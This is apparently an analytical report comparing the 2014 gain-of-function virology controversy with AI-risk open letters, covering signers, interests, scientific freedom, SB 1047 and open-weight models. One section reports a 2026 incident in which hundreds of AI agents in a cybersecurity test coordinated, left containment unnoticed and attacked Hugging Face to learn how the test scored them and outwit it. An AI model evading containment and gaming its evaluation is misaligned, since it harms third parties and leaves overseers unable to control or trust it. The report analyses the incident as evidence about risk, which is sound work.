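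But Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier wrote down every step of their calculations, so each side could find the other's weakest assumptions. A researcher who answers "10 percent" in a survey shows no reasoning for critics to inspect. The surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common among AI researchers, which is enough to justify studying the danger. They are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, and no government could use them to work out how long a pause should last.

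### What the AI agent incidents add

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to outwit it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know the attack was happening, according to Insider.gr, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

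This is strong evidence on some questions that had been largely theoretical. It shows that current agents can leave an environment meant to contain them, that they can coordinate in large numbers, and that a leading developer can fail to notice. Anyone whose low estimate of AI risk depended on containment working should raise that estimate.

However, these incidents are not enough to calculate an accident rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby could divide a number of infections by a number of laboratory-years. The public knows of several AI escapes but not how many comparable tests ran without one. Developers could usefully publish that figure, but it would soon be out of date. Laboratory workers made much the same mistakes in 2014 as in 2004, whereas the next generation of agents may be far more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

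The second input is missing for AI. The chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic came from models of how flu spreads, and flu has caused pandemics. No equivalent model connects a computer intrusion with mass death. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much more capable system might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, answered that making one is so delicate that the attempt would more likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that the predictions are too vague to disprove.

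For these reasons, the July attack should change estimates of a loss of control much more than estimates of extinction. Its limited damage also gives sceptics little evidence that the risk is low. Fouchier pointed to more than a century of influenza research without a recorded release, but even a record that long could not rule out a rare disaster, and AI agents of this kind have existed for only a few years.

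Smaller harms may eventually provide better evidence. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, that estimates the chance of AI disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Its AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Those figures are as hard to verify as the others, but the forecasts for smaller disasters can be checked within a few years. If smaller disasters are more frequent than predicted, the estimates for the largest ones are probably too low as well.

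## Which disciplines signed

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the laboratory virologist Ron Fouchier reached very different estimates of the risk. The several hundred scientists who signed one of the 2014 statements divided along similar lines. Edelmann and fellow sociologists measured how well a scientist's field and collaborators predicted which statement the scientist signed.

### The 378 signers of 2014

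Edelmann and colleagues matched 378 names from the two petitions with 19,257 scientific papers. They drew a network of signers who had written papers together before the dispute. To work out what each signer mainly studied, they used a topic model, a statistical method that groups papers by the words that tend to occur together. The model produced eight topics: virology, immunology, cellular biochemistry, HIV vaccines and drugs, public health, social aspects of health, evolutionary genetics, and genetic sequencing.

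They then used logistic regression to estimate the probability, p, that a signer had chosen Scientists for Science over the Cambridge statement. In simplified form, the model was:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (collaborators who signed Scientists for Science) + b₂ × (collaborators who signed the Cambridge statement) + research topics + other characteristics

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of choosing Scientists for Science. If b₁ were 0.7, each additional collaborator on that side would roughly double the odds. The other characteristics included the signer's number of papers and collaborators, degree of specialisation, gender, qualifications, career length and country. Including them makes it possible to compare signers who are alike in these respects but work in different fields or with different people.

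Considered separately, a scientist's field and collaborators each predicted which side they chose. But virologists mostly write papers with other virologists, so an apparent effect of collaborators could be an effect of field, or the reverse. When Edelmann and colleagues put both into one model, the results differed between the two camps. For Scientists for Science, working in virology, immunology or, less strongly, cellular biochemistry still predicted signing, while the effect of having collaborators on that side shrank considerably.

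Signers of the Cambridge statement tended to work in public health, evolutionary genetics, HIV vaccines and drugs, or the social aspects of health. These fields predicted little about who signed once the model included collaborators, while having collaborators who signed the statement remained a strong predictor throughout.

Edelmann and colleagues had expected something like this because earlier psychological research had found that people give less weight to advice the more they know about a task. Scientists far from the disputed experiments should therefore depend more on their peers. The team concluded that supporters of the research drew on knowledge of their own discipline, including familiarity with laboratory safety measures. They thought the opponents came from a looser set of fields, shared a concern about epidemics, and often joined through people they knew.

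That reading is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. The study is cross-sectional, so it compares people at one point in time and does not track changes in their opinions. Because it uses only collaborations from before the dispute, signing cannot have brought the collaborators together, but scientists with similar attitudes to risk may have chosen to work together years earlier. Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that such a model cannot fully identify a causal effect of peers, though they tested how sensitive their results were to hidden differences between signers.

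The weak effect of collaborators among virologists is also poor evidence that they decided independently. People in a close-knit field learn their views on safety from teachers and colleagues, and the model may count that influence as an effect of the field.

The study is also limited to people who signed. Suppose there are 1,000 virologists, of whom 80 sign the defence of the research and 10 sign the criticism. Nearly nine in ten signers then defend the research, but 91 percent of the virologists have signed neither statement. The study shows which side the virologists who signed chose, but it is little evidence of what virologists in general thought.

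Signing the Scientists for Science statement also did not always mean supporting gain-of-function research. The statement never mentioned it, and a few people signed both texts. One reader commented on Scientists for Science that they supported research on dangerous pathogens but seriously doubted the value of gain-of-function experiments. A scientist with the same view could have signed, and the study would have counted them as a supporter.

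The most important difficulty is that "familiarity" can mean several things. A virologist who works in a high-containment laboratory knows more than most epidemiologists about how often gloves tear and what happens next. The same virologist may also depend on that laboratory for a career, and may be too used to its dangers to notice them. Greater knowledge, career dependence and habituation to danger would all produce the same statistical result.

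Studies of other technologies have found similar differences between disciplines. *Experts’ moral views on gene drive technologies*, an interview study about genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations, cites earlier work in which natural scientists expected fewer hazards from a synthetic biology project than social scientists did. In the study's own interviews, natural scientists were somewhat more inclined to favour using gene drives, but so were philosophers, ethicists and policymakers, so people who work outside the laboratory are not reliably more cautious.

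### The founders of the two groups

The Cambridge Working Group's 18 original signatories came from a mix of fields. The group listed only their names and institutions, so the table below classifies each person by their main field of research or work in 2014.

| Field | Signers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology, public health and health security | Fisman, Galvani, Inglesby, Lipsitch, Osterholm, Salathé, Simonsen | 7 |
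| Microbiology, immunology and molecular biology | Bloom, Casadevall, Ebright, Imperiale, Relman, Roberts | 6 |
| Law and ethics | Attaran, Evans, Vöneky | 3 |
| Policy and advocacy organisations | Hale, Hammond | 2 |

Some people could fit in two rows. Barry Bloom, for example, was an immunologist who had led a school of public health. Moving him would not change the overall picture, in which epidemiologists form the largest group and a third of the founders are laboratory scientists. The critics therefore included experimental biologists, but only Michael Imperiale worked mainly on viruses, and he did not study influenza.

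The scientists who joined them over the next two weeks fit the pattern that Edelmann and colleagues later found. Avian Flu Diary named the epidemic modeler Neil Ferguson, the virus evolution researcher Andrew Rambaut, and Klaus Stöhr of the vaccine maker Novartis.

Scientists for Science was much more uniform. A copy of its founding list has 37 names, one more than CIDRAP reported, and most are those of virologists. The exceptions included Dickson Despommier, a parasitologist, and Wyndham Lathem, who studied the plague bacterium. Only about a quarter of the 37 worked mainly on influenza, so most were defending experiments they did not perform themselves. Both groups had Nobel laureates among their founders, so scientific prestige does not distinguish them.

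### Who signed the AI statements

No comparable analysis of the AI signers seems to exist. The closest work is on co-authorship in AI safety, which concentrates on whether people can control advanced systems, and AI ethics, which concentrates on harms such as discrimination and exploitation. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one of these two research communities. A handful of researchers provided most of the links between them, and removing even a few of those researchers from the network made the separation much sharper.

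This resembles the divided network of 2014, but it does not show who signed which letter. Both communities also think AI needs more oversight, so they do not correspond to the defenders and critics of gain-of-function research. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) goes further and argues that close examination does not support the supposed split between ethics and safety. For example, the pause letter cited research by Laura Weidinger of Google on the ethical and social risks of language models, and she signed Pacing the Frontier in 2026.

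Without a published analysis, the best option is to count names. The table below covers three groups of signers: the first 12 participants whom Struckman and Kupiec quote by name in their study of the pause letter, the first 100 names on the Center for AI Safety's list for the extinction statement, and all four signers of the counter-statement by the critics who had written about "stochastic parrots".

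Each person is counted once, by job title or main field. Founders and senior executives of businesses count as company leaders even if they are also researchers. For the extinction statement, "AI researchers" means the remaining signatories whom the center labels AI scientists.

| Group | Pause letter (12) | Extinction statement (100) | "Stochastic parrots" reply (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine-learning researchers | 5 | 42 | 2 |
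| Company leaders | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| Other scientists and engineers | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Ethicists, philosophers, lawyers, linguists and social scientists | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Politics, policy and public life | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The pause letter column is only a rough indication, because it covers a dozen of more than 30,000 signers. Most of the dozen were academics, including Benjamin Kuipers and Phillip Isola, who research AI, and the ethicist Peter Reiner. Another was the chief executive of a small research company, but none led a company that could have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4.

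The extinction statement attracted many more executives. Of the 27 company leaders among the first 100 names, 18 held posts at companies that develop AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. But the center lists its best-known signers first, which inflates the number of leaders. Only eight of the next 100 names are company leaders by the same rule. The center labels 52 signers in each hundred as AI scientists, including some of the executives. The titles come from a later version of the list, since two signers appear as co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk did not launch until July 2023.

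Counting signers by discipline can obscure what they work on. Two signers of the counter-statement trained in computer science and two in linguistics, but all four are known for their work on AI ethics. Similarly, the center classes Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, as an AI scientist.

Only organisations signed the open-weights letter of July 2026, so it has no disciplines to count. According to Willison, they included Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation. Everyone who signed Pacing the Frontier, published the same month, worked at an AI company, and 13 of the 20 signers displayed at the top of its site were founders, chief officers or vice-presidents. Nearly half of all the signers at launch came from Anthropic, which had 546, compared with 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, according to figures reproduced by thezvi. The total therefore reflects opinion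 at one company more than the phrase "employees of frontier AI companies" suggests.

### Defending and warning about one's own work

In 2014 the scientists closest to the disputed experiments mostly defended them, whereas many of the people closest to AI have warned about it. By July 2026 those who had warned about AI included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, whose job is to make models more capable.

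Both fields have exceptions. Imperiale and Ian Lipkin, both experienced virus researchers, signed the Cambridge statement, and the influenza researchers had voluntarily halted their own experiments in 2012. In AI, the Center for AI Safety noted in 2023 that no leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement. Three years later Meta's chief scientist signed Pacing the Frontier, but Mark Zuckerberg's essay of the same day showed the company was still divided. The blogger thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list of signers' employers. Most employees had not signed on launch day, so the contrast is clearest among prominent people.

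Much of the difference comes from what the statements asked for. The Cambridge statement would have stopped particular experiments that Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka were doing, whereas Pacing the Frontier would not have stopped any of its signers' work. The pause letter is the fairer comparison, and the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign it. So in both fields, the people in charge of the disputed work did not support an immediate halt imposed from outside.

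The companies also employ many people whose job is to make AI safe. Four of the 20 most prominent signers of Pacing the Frontier had job titles that mentioned safety, alignment, resilience or interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A Google DeepMind signer who goes by Xerxes wrote that he had dedicated his career to the field because AI could go very well or very badly. The nearest equivalent to these safety staff in virology would be biosafety officers, whose warnings would seem less surprising than an experimenter's. Some signers were therefore warning about risks they were hired to reduce, rather than turning against their own work, though this does not explain why chief scientists signed.

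A third explanation is that familiarity affects researchers differently in each field. Virologists know the equipment, training and procedures that protect them, and have often seen these work. AI researchers have few established safeguards to trust. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her in a decade of working on AI. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, described the recent pace as a shock even after three years of evaluating what models can do. Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

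If this is right, closeness to a technology makes people more confident when tested safeguards exist and less confident when they don't. It would also support Edelmann and colleagues' view that virologists drew on real knowledge. But the comments come from people who chose to sign and wanted to explain why, and others with the same experience may have found nothing alarming in it.

### Grants, careers and the reputation of microbiology

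The simplest explanation for the virologists' position is that they were protecting their funding. Avian Flu Diary noted that this research, often paid for by governments, can bring laboratories large grants, publicity and prestige. A rule could also end a scientist's work without banning it, since confining the experiments to laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, would have excluded most US university laboratories.

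The charge has some force against Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose own projects were at stake, but is much weaker against the others. Edelmann and colleagues pointed out that the vast majority of people in the debate had no direct interest in gain-of-function research, and therefore no simple financial motive. If money for these experiments were the main reason for signing, we would expect the influenza specialists to have signed and most other virologists not to have.

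A broader professional interest is harder to dismiss. The Scientists for Science signers said they were united in ensuring that public health is not compromised and that the reputation of science, "and microbiology in particular, is defended". A virologist who studied measles might reasonably have feared that limits on influenza experiments would spread to other viruses. That fear is self-interested, but it is also a legitimate concern about badly drawn rules, because restricting ordinary virology would harm patients as well as virologists.

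The critics may have had interests at stake too. Lipsitch and Alison Galvani had recommended vaccine research as a safer use of the money. The Cambridge founders included the head of a foundation for vaccine research, and Stöhr worked for a company that sold vaccines. Demand for risk assessments could bring epidemiologists grants and influence. There is no evidence that these interests determined what they signed, but anyone who discounts the virologists' views because of their grants should apply the same test to the critics.

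A reader commenting beneath the Scientists for Science statement suggested sorting the signers on both sides by how much they gained from the research. The published lists were no help with this because they gave names and institutions but no grants or other interests.

### Market position and philanthropy in AI

The first criticisms of the pause letter concerned Musk. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported in March 2023 that his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, a correction of the story's earlier description of it as the primary donor. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn 2023) lists Musk as a signatory, along with Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while its competitors caught up, and Musk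 launched one of those competitors four months after the letter.

These facts are a good reason to be cautious about Musk's signature. They explain much less about why the academics signed, most of whom had no company that could benefit. A donor's money can help an organisation write and publicise a letter, but it does not explain why a professor with no connection to the donor would sign it.

Philanthropy has a wider role in AI safety, and much of the field depends on a few wealthy donors. The extinction statement's signers include Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the funder Open Philanthropy, and Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive. Three other signers worked at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing extreme risks. Researchers who receive such money may gain if more people fear AI, much as virologists may gain if more people fear a natural pandemic. But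 donors also choose researchers who already share their concerns, so a grant does not prove that the money caused a researcher's concern.

When company leaders signed the extinction statement, the accusation against signers changed from trying to catch up with competitors to trying to stay ahead of them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records that critics accused prominent signers of trying to build a "moat" against competitors. Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the statement open interference with regulation. Others noted that some signers were executives who could have paused their own companies' work.

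The accusation that large AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors rests on a sound economic argument. Tests, audits and licences often cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take up a larger share of the small company's budget. The investment firm a16z argued in a Wall Street Journal article that the true purpose of AI safety regulation was to suppress open-source work and deter start-ups. The firm gave a reason the largest companies might want such rules, but a possible benefit to them is not evidence of the rules' purpose. The firm also makes money by investing in start-ups, so its own argument could be called self-interested too.

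A contributor to the online discussion *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* replied that most signers were academics, who would gain nothing from barriers to competition. The count above partly supports this, since only about a quarter of the first 100 signers listed a job at a company developing AI. Academics are not always independent of these companies, though. Further down the list, Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse each list both a university and Anthropic as employers, and Isola had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher. The same contributor noted that professors might have another motive, since warning about extinction could divert attention from present harms that their own research contributes to.

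By July 2026 the leading companies were recommending different safety policies, each of which suited the company's own business. Axios compared the recommendations. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, argued for open models. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed ones, wanted mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips for China. They also disagreed about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The open-weights letter defended it as a normal technique, while Amodei wanted a crackdown on its industrial use. Distillation helps companies produce cheap models and can weaken the market for expensive ones, so both positions are consistent with the companies' interests.

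The employees' statement fits this pattern less well. Its signers included John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Edward Hughes of Inherent, whose companies are smaller than the market leaders, and staff at Meta, whose chief executive was arguing for broad access to AI. Many employees also own shares in their companies, and a slowdown could reduce the value of those shares. Even so, a slowdown that applied to everyone might protect the leading companies from challengers. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since rivals who agree to limit output may be acting as a cartel. According to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, some signers warned that any system for pacing AI should not favour a handful of large companies over smaller ones.

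The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* described the moat accusation as unproven. It also quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the signers' employers, "They could just stop." That criticism is fair when applied to chief executives such as Amodei, but most of the signers were ordinary employees, who could resign or protest but not stop a training run. Executives usually answer that a competitor would take the lead, but someone who simply wanted to continue would say the same.

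### Why an interest does not refute an argument

Companies can influence rules without corrupting them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues say regulatory capture occurs when an industry takes over regulation so that the rules serve private interests ahead of public welfare. They also call industry participation important to policymaking, because governments need information that only companies have. To show capture, a critic would therefore have to show that a proposed rule serves the companies at the public's expense, not just that a company supports it.

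A virologist with a large grant may be right that a laboratory is safe, and a chief executive who would profit from licensing may be right that an unlicensed model is dangerous. An interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Nearly every informed person in these debates has some interest, so ignoring everyone who has one would leave few people who understand the subject.

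Disclosure would make checking easier. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values*, written after a dispute over regulating chemicals that affect hormones, argues that scientists serve society better by being open about how interests and values may influence their reasoning than by trying to separate science strictly from policy. These statements could list each signer's relevant grants, shareholdings and paid positions next to their name. Readers could then see whether support came mainly from people who stood to gain, though they still wouldn't know anyone's motives.

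Signers' interests also matter more when their statement gives no argument. The extinction statement gives none, so readers can rely only on the signers' expertise and honesty, which makes their interests highly relevant. Fouchier's interests matter much less in judging his published risk estimate, because its unmeasured assumptions would be just as weak if he had no stake in the research.

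## Claims of scientific freedom

People who oppose limits on research often appeal to scientific freedom. They may mean that scientists should be free to choose their research questions, that they should be free to publish their results, that governments should fund good research even when it is controversial, or that the profession should regulate itself. The table gives an example of each claim from the two disputes.

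| Claim | Example in virology | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research question | Making a flu virus to see whether it can spread among mammals | Training a model of any size |
| Publication | Printing a paper with all its methods | Releasing a model's weights |
| Public money | A government grant | Subsidised computing power |
| Self-regulation | Review by scientific peers and safety committees | Companies' voluntary safety commitments |

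A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. A government that refuses a grant still leaves the applicant free to publish results obtained with other funding, and one that censors a paper may not have objected to the experiment.

Scientists for Science relied mainly on two of the claims: the choice of research and, in part, self-regulation. They preferred safe facilities "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done", and they trusted peer reviewers and safety committees. Their statement does not mention publication or use the word "freedom". They argued that the research was safe and useful. That argument fails if the research turns out to be dangerous or useless, whereas a right to do research would depend less heavily on the results.

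### Asilomar as a disputed precedent

The two groups of 2014 drew different lessons from the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, the year before the conference. At the conference they matched containment to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment, and they advised against doing the most dangerous kinds with the facilities then available. Each side could find support in these rules, because most were about containment, as Scientists for Science would have wanted, but a few ruled out types of experiment.

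The Cambridge Working Group admired Asilomar because it had "engaged scientists in proposing rules", while Scientists for Science thought existing regulation had made it a poor precedent. But that regulation did not necessarily address the critics' concern. In *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier and colleagues, 2014), a written debate among five scientists from both camps, Marc Lipsitch complained that researchers had begun making these viruses without anyone assessing quantitatively whether the benefits justified the risk.

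Not all the founders of Scientists for Science rejected the precedent of the Asilomar conference. According to a reader's notes on the podcast where Vincent Racaniello proposed the group, a speaker called Dickson, presumably his fellow founder Dickson Despommier, favoured a similar conference.

Michael Imperiale, who signed both statements, was more interested in what happened after the conference. He suggested a committee like the one that oversaw recombinant DNA research in the United States, which reviewed fewer kinds of work as experience accumulated. A pathogen committee could start with strict rules and then exempt experiments that proved safe. This would partly address the fear that temporary limits become permanent, but only if the committee were willing to give up some of its power.

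David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and one of the Cambridge signers, thought it unethical to put the public at risk and then consult only scientists, or only a small group of them. His view counts against Asilomar as a complete model, because a meeting at which scientists write their own rules is self-regulation, even when the rules are strict. It does not contradict the Cambridge signers, who had called Asilomar only a possible "starting point".

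### The bird flu papers and the Dutch export licence

The dispute over publishing the bird flu experiments began only after the experiments were finished. Ron Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in 2011, before governments began to consider what to do about the paper. The NSABB wanted the published versions to omit the most sensitive details, then changed its mind in March 2012. *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017), an anonymous rewording of a news report, outlines that reversal most clearly. It is a weak source, though its dates for the later events broadly agree with those in better sources.

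By then the Dutch government had also objected. On 7 March the health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) adds that the secretary for foreign trade reportedly thought the government could prevent publication. The permit requirement came from a 2009 European regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to slides from a talk on the case, available from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the government considered an export permit the only instrument it had.

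Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, then applied under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) says he might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper on similar experiments appeared in Nature on 2 May, and Fouchier's followed in Science on 22 June.

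Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, still wanted to overturn the principle that scientists need a licence to publish, and took the government to court. It lost in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would now need a permit too. An Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015, on 22 June according to the UNODA slides and 15 July according to Arms Control Law. The judges held that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence. They did not decide that the government had been wrong, and after three years of litigation it was still unclear whether a virologist needed the state's permission to publish.

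The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission in its *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015). The society pointed out that the rule had held Fouchier's paper back while Kawaoka's went ahead, and that nobody knew whether the government would have allowed publication in a European journal. These are good objections to the rule. If the information was dangerous, readers in Europe or America could misuse it just as easily wherever the journal had its office. The Commission had already received a letter from 56 critics of the research in December 2013.

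The restriction on Fouchier was mild in practice. His paper appeared seven weeks after Kawaoka's, and the licence may not have caused all of that gap. The threat of prison for submitting a manuscript was much more serious, and could discourage scientists who had less support from their employers.

In the 2014 debate, Fouchier argued that scientists should by default publish all the details of their experiments. He believed that US courts already treat unclassified academic research as public, so removing parts of a manuscript would be pointless. Relman disagreed. He noted that researchers already withhold results to protect patents, commercial secrets and privacy, and he thought safety was at least as good a reason. He wanted any restriction to end once there was some protection against the new danger, such as a countermeasure. But he admitted that the only accepted legal mechanism for restricting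 publication was to classify the work.

Paul Duprex of Scientists for Science also wanted scientists to publish everything. Results spread through laboratory meetings, seminars and lunch conversations long before they reach a journal, and he could not imagine how anyone would regulate this. He concluded that the best time for oversight is when researchers conduct the experiment, because they need an institution and outside funding. Relman similarly thought that discussing research before it begins is far more effective than discussing it after the results are in.

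Their agreement is a problem for people who want complete freedom both to experiment and to publish. If scientists may publish every result, the only way to keep a dangerous result from spreading is to prevent the experiment, so a strong claim to freedom of publication makes limits on experiments easier to justify. Duprex accepted part of this argument. He wanted universities and funders to review worrying proposals in advance, but he opposed limits on whole types of experiment.

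### Freedom of inquiry and risks to other people

The critics replied to the appeal to freedom that a researcher's right to ask a question does not include a right to endanger other people while answering it. Relman wrote that the principle of sharing knowledge freely "does not trump our obligation to prevent undue harm". Lipsitch thought the public should know about research that endangers large numbers of people and have a say in it. On this view, chemists may study explosives, but a rule against testing them in a residential street is not an objectionable restriction on chemistry.

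This answer is convincing but incomplete. It explains how the critics could support most research on dangerous pathogens. Lipsitch estimated that the 2014 US funding pause affected about 18 projects. But all work on pathogens carries some risk to outsiders, as Relman acknowledged, so the principle cannot forbid every experiment that might harm somebody and needs a threshold. Relman's threshold was the creation of highly transmissible and highly harmful agents that do not exist in nature.

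Restricting scientists' methods can also restrict which questions they can answer. Fouchier argued that statistical comparisons and models can show that a mutation and a trait occur together, but can rarely prove that one causes the other. He thought that proving causation usually requires making the change and observing what happens. If he was right, scientists who are barred from making a virus may be unable to answer the question. Lipsitch thought there was sometimes an alternative. Some researchers wanted to make coronaviruses more harmful so that laboratory animals would develop a disease like the human one, and he suggested altering the animals instead. Whether a restriction prevents scientists from answering a question therefore has to be judged case by case.

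The defenders had a stronger case when they complained that the rules were vague. Imperiale asked what "reasonably" meant in the funding pause's definition of the experiments it covered. Duprex warned that many microbiologists, including some who had never worked on influenza, adapt organisms in comparable ways. A scientist who cannot tell whether a rule applies may abandon harmless work to be safe, a loss of freedom that the critics had no reason to want either.

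### Openness as a safety measure in AI

In AI, people who appeal to scientific freedom usually argue for openness. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* has 1,821 signatures. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who cited it against a Californian AI bill, date it to 31 October 2023. The signers included the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the serving digital ministers of France and Taiwan. Others worked for Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which released or hosted open models.

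The signers conceded that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous", and that badly chosen regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They hoped openness would help independent researchers study AI, help regulators monitor it, and let new developers enter the market. They acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so signing did not commit anyone to releasing every model.

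Their argument from scrutiny is that developers overlook faults in their own products, so if more people can inspect a product, more of its faults will be found and repaired, making it safer. Open-source software often works this way, because users whose computers are vulnerable want the repaired version.

The last step is weaker for open-weight models. If outsiders discover that a model will help with a crime, the developer can release an improved version, but the old one remains on other people's computers. Most users may switch, but a criminal has good reason to keep the old version because its flaw makes it useful to him. Developers can still learn from scrutiny of a released model how to build the next one, but that scrutiny may do little about the model already released.

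A company could also let outsiders examine a model without releasing it to everyone, by giving the weights to approved researchers under supervision. That would avoid some of the danger, but the company would choose its own examiners and could exclude the most critical ones. The Mozilla signers therefore had a good argument for independent access but a less complete one for unrestricted release.

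### The academic letters on SB 1047

In 2024 this general dispute turned to a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which the governor eventually vetoed. In its later form, the bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level no existing model had reached. It would have required developers to test these models for severe risks and take reasonable precautions.

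Academics wrote on both sides. CalChamber (2024), a business lobby that opposed the bill, quotes a statement against it by researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. They called the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", criticised the science of predicting AI risk, and feared that companies would stop releasing the open models that academics study. In September, *Open Letter* asked the governor to veto the bill, saying it would "stifle open-source AI development". Three Berkeley professors head its list of 228 names, but at least four people appear twice, and company founders and executives far outnumber professors.

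Other Berkeley professors, including Stuart Russell and Bin Yu, signed *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu and colleagues, 2024). They agreed that open models help some kinds of research. But they compared AI with other fields in which researchers "sometimes conclude that their research poses more risks than benefits", and argued that this might be true of some future models. They wrote that an open-weight model, once released, "can never be taken back", and that a company which faces no consequences should not decide alone whether to release one.

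None of the academics was likely to spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill threatened their own experiments only indirectly. They feared losing access to models that others had built. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom CalChamber also quotes, asked how universities would train students without access to suitable models. Mozilla (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor that parts of it would directly harm researchers who depend on open-source technology. Fouchier's complaint was different, because the state had told him that he could not publish his own work without permission.

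Li also objected that the bill required a "kill switch", which might make programs disappear after people had downloaded and built on them. Pillay and Booth (2024) reported in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* that an amended version exempted developers from the shutdown duty once a model had left their control. This removed the most alarming part of her objection, but developers who failed to take reasonable care could still be liable if their model enabled mass casualties or $500 million of damage from certain grave causes.

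Supporters said this left researchers considerable freedom. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed that the bill had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training a model. In that respect it was less restrictive than the Dutch rule, which made Fouchier ask for permission before he published. But the prospect of paying for a disaster can also stop a company from releasing a model. Russell and colleagues accepted this and thought it desirable where the risk was real and unreasonable. The two groups of academics mostly agreed that the bill would make developers more cautious about open models, but disagreed about whether that caution would be justified.

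Opponents found the term "reasonable care" unclear, just as Imperiale had found "reasonably" unclear. A think-tank analyst who signed the veto letter predicted that developers would copy one another's precautions to avoid being sued, rather than try anything better. Russell and colleagues considered the term's flexibility an advantage, because a law that fixed particular tests would soon be out of date.

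The opponents also had some official evidence supporting them. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open weights at that time. The report recommended that the government monitor these models for emerging risks. That advice suited the models of 2024, but the bill was about more powerful ones that did not yet exist.

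### The open-weights letter and the problem of recall

Models had improved greatly by July 2026, when technology companies published the open-weights letter. The letter's immediate cause was the arrival of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The list of signers grew from 25 organisations on the first day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*) to 77 soon afterwards, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication.

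The signers repeated the argument from scrutiny and also criticized secrecy. They wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can test an open model and develop safeguards for it. They compared this with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. They also argued that open models let universities and small firms use advanced AI without training their own, and that customers who hold the weights do not depend on a single supplier. These last points are about competition and cost more than science.

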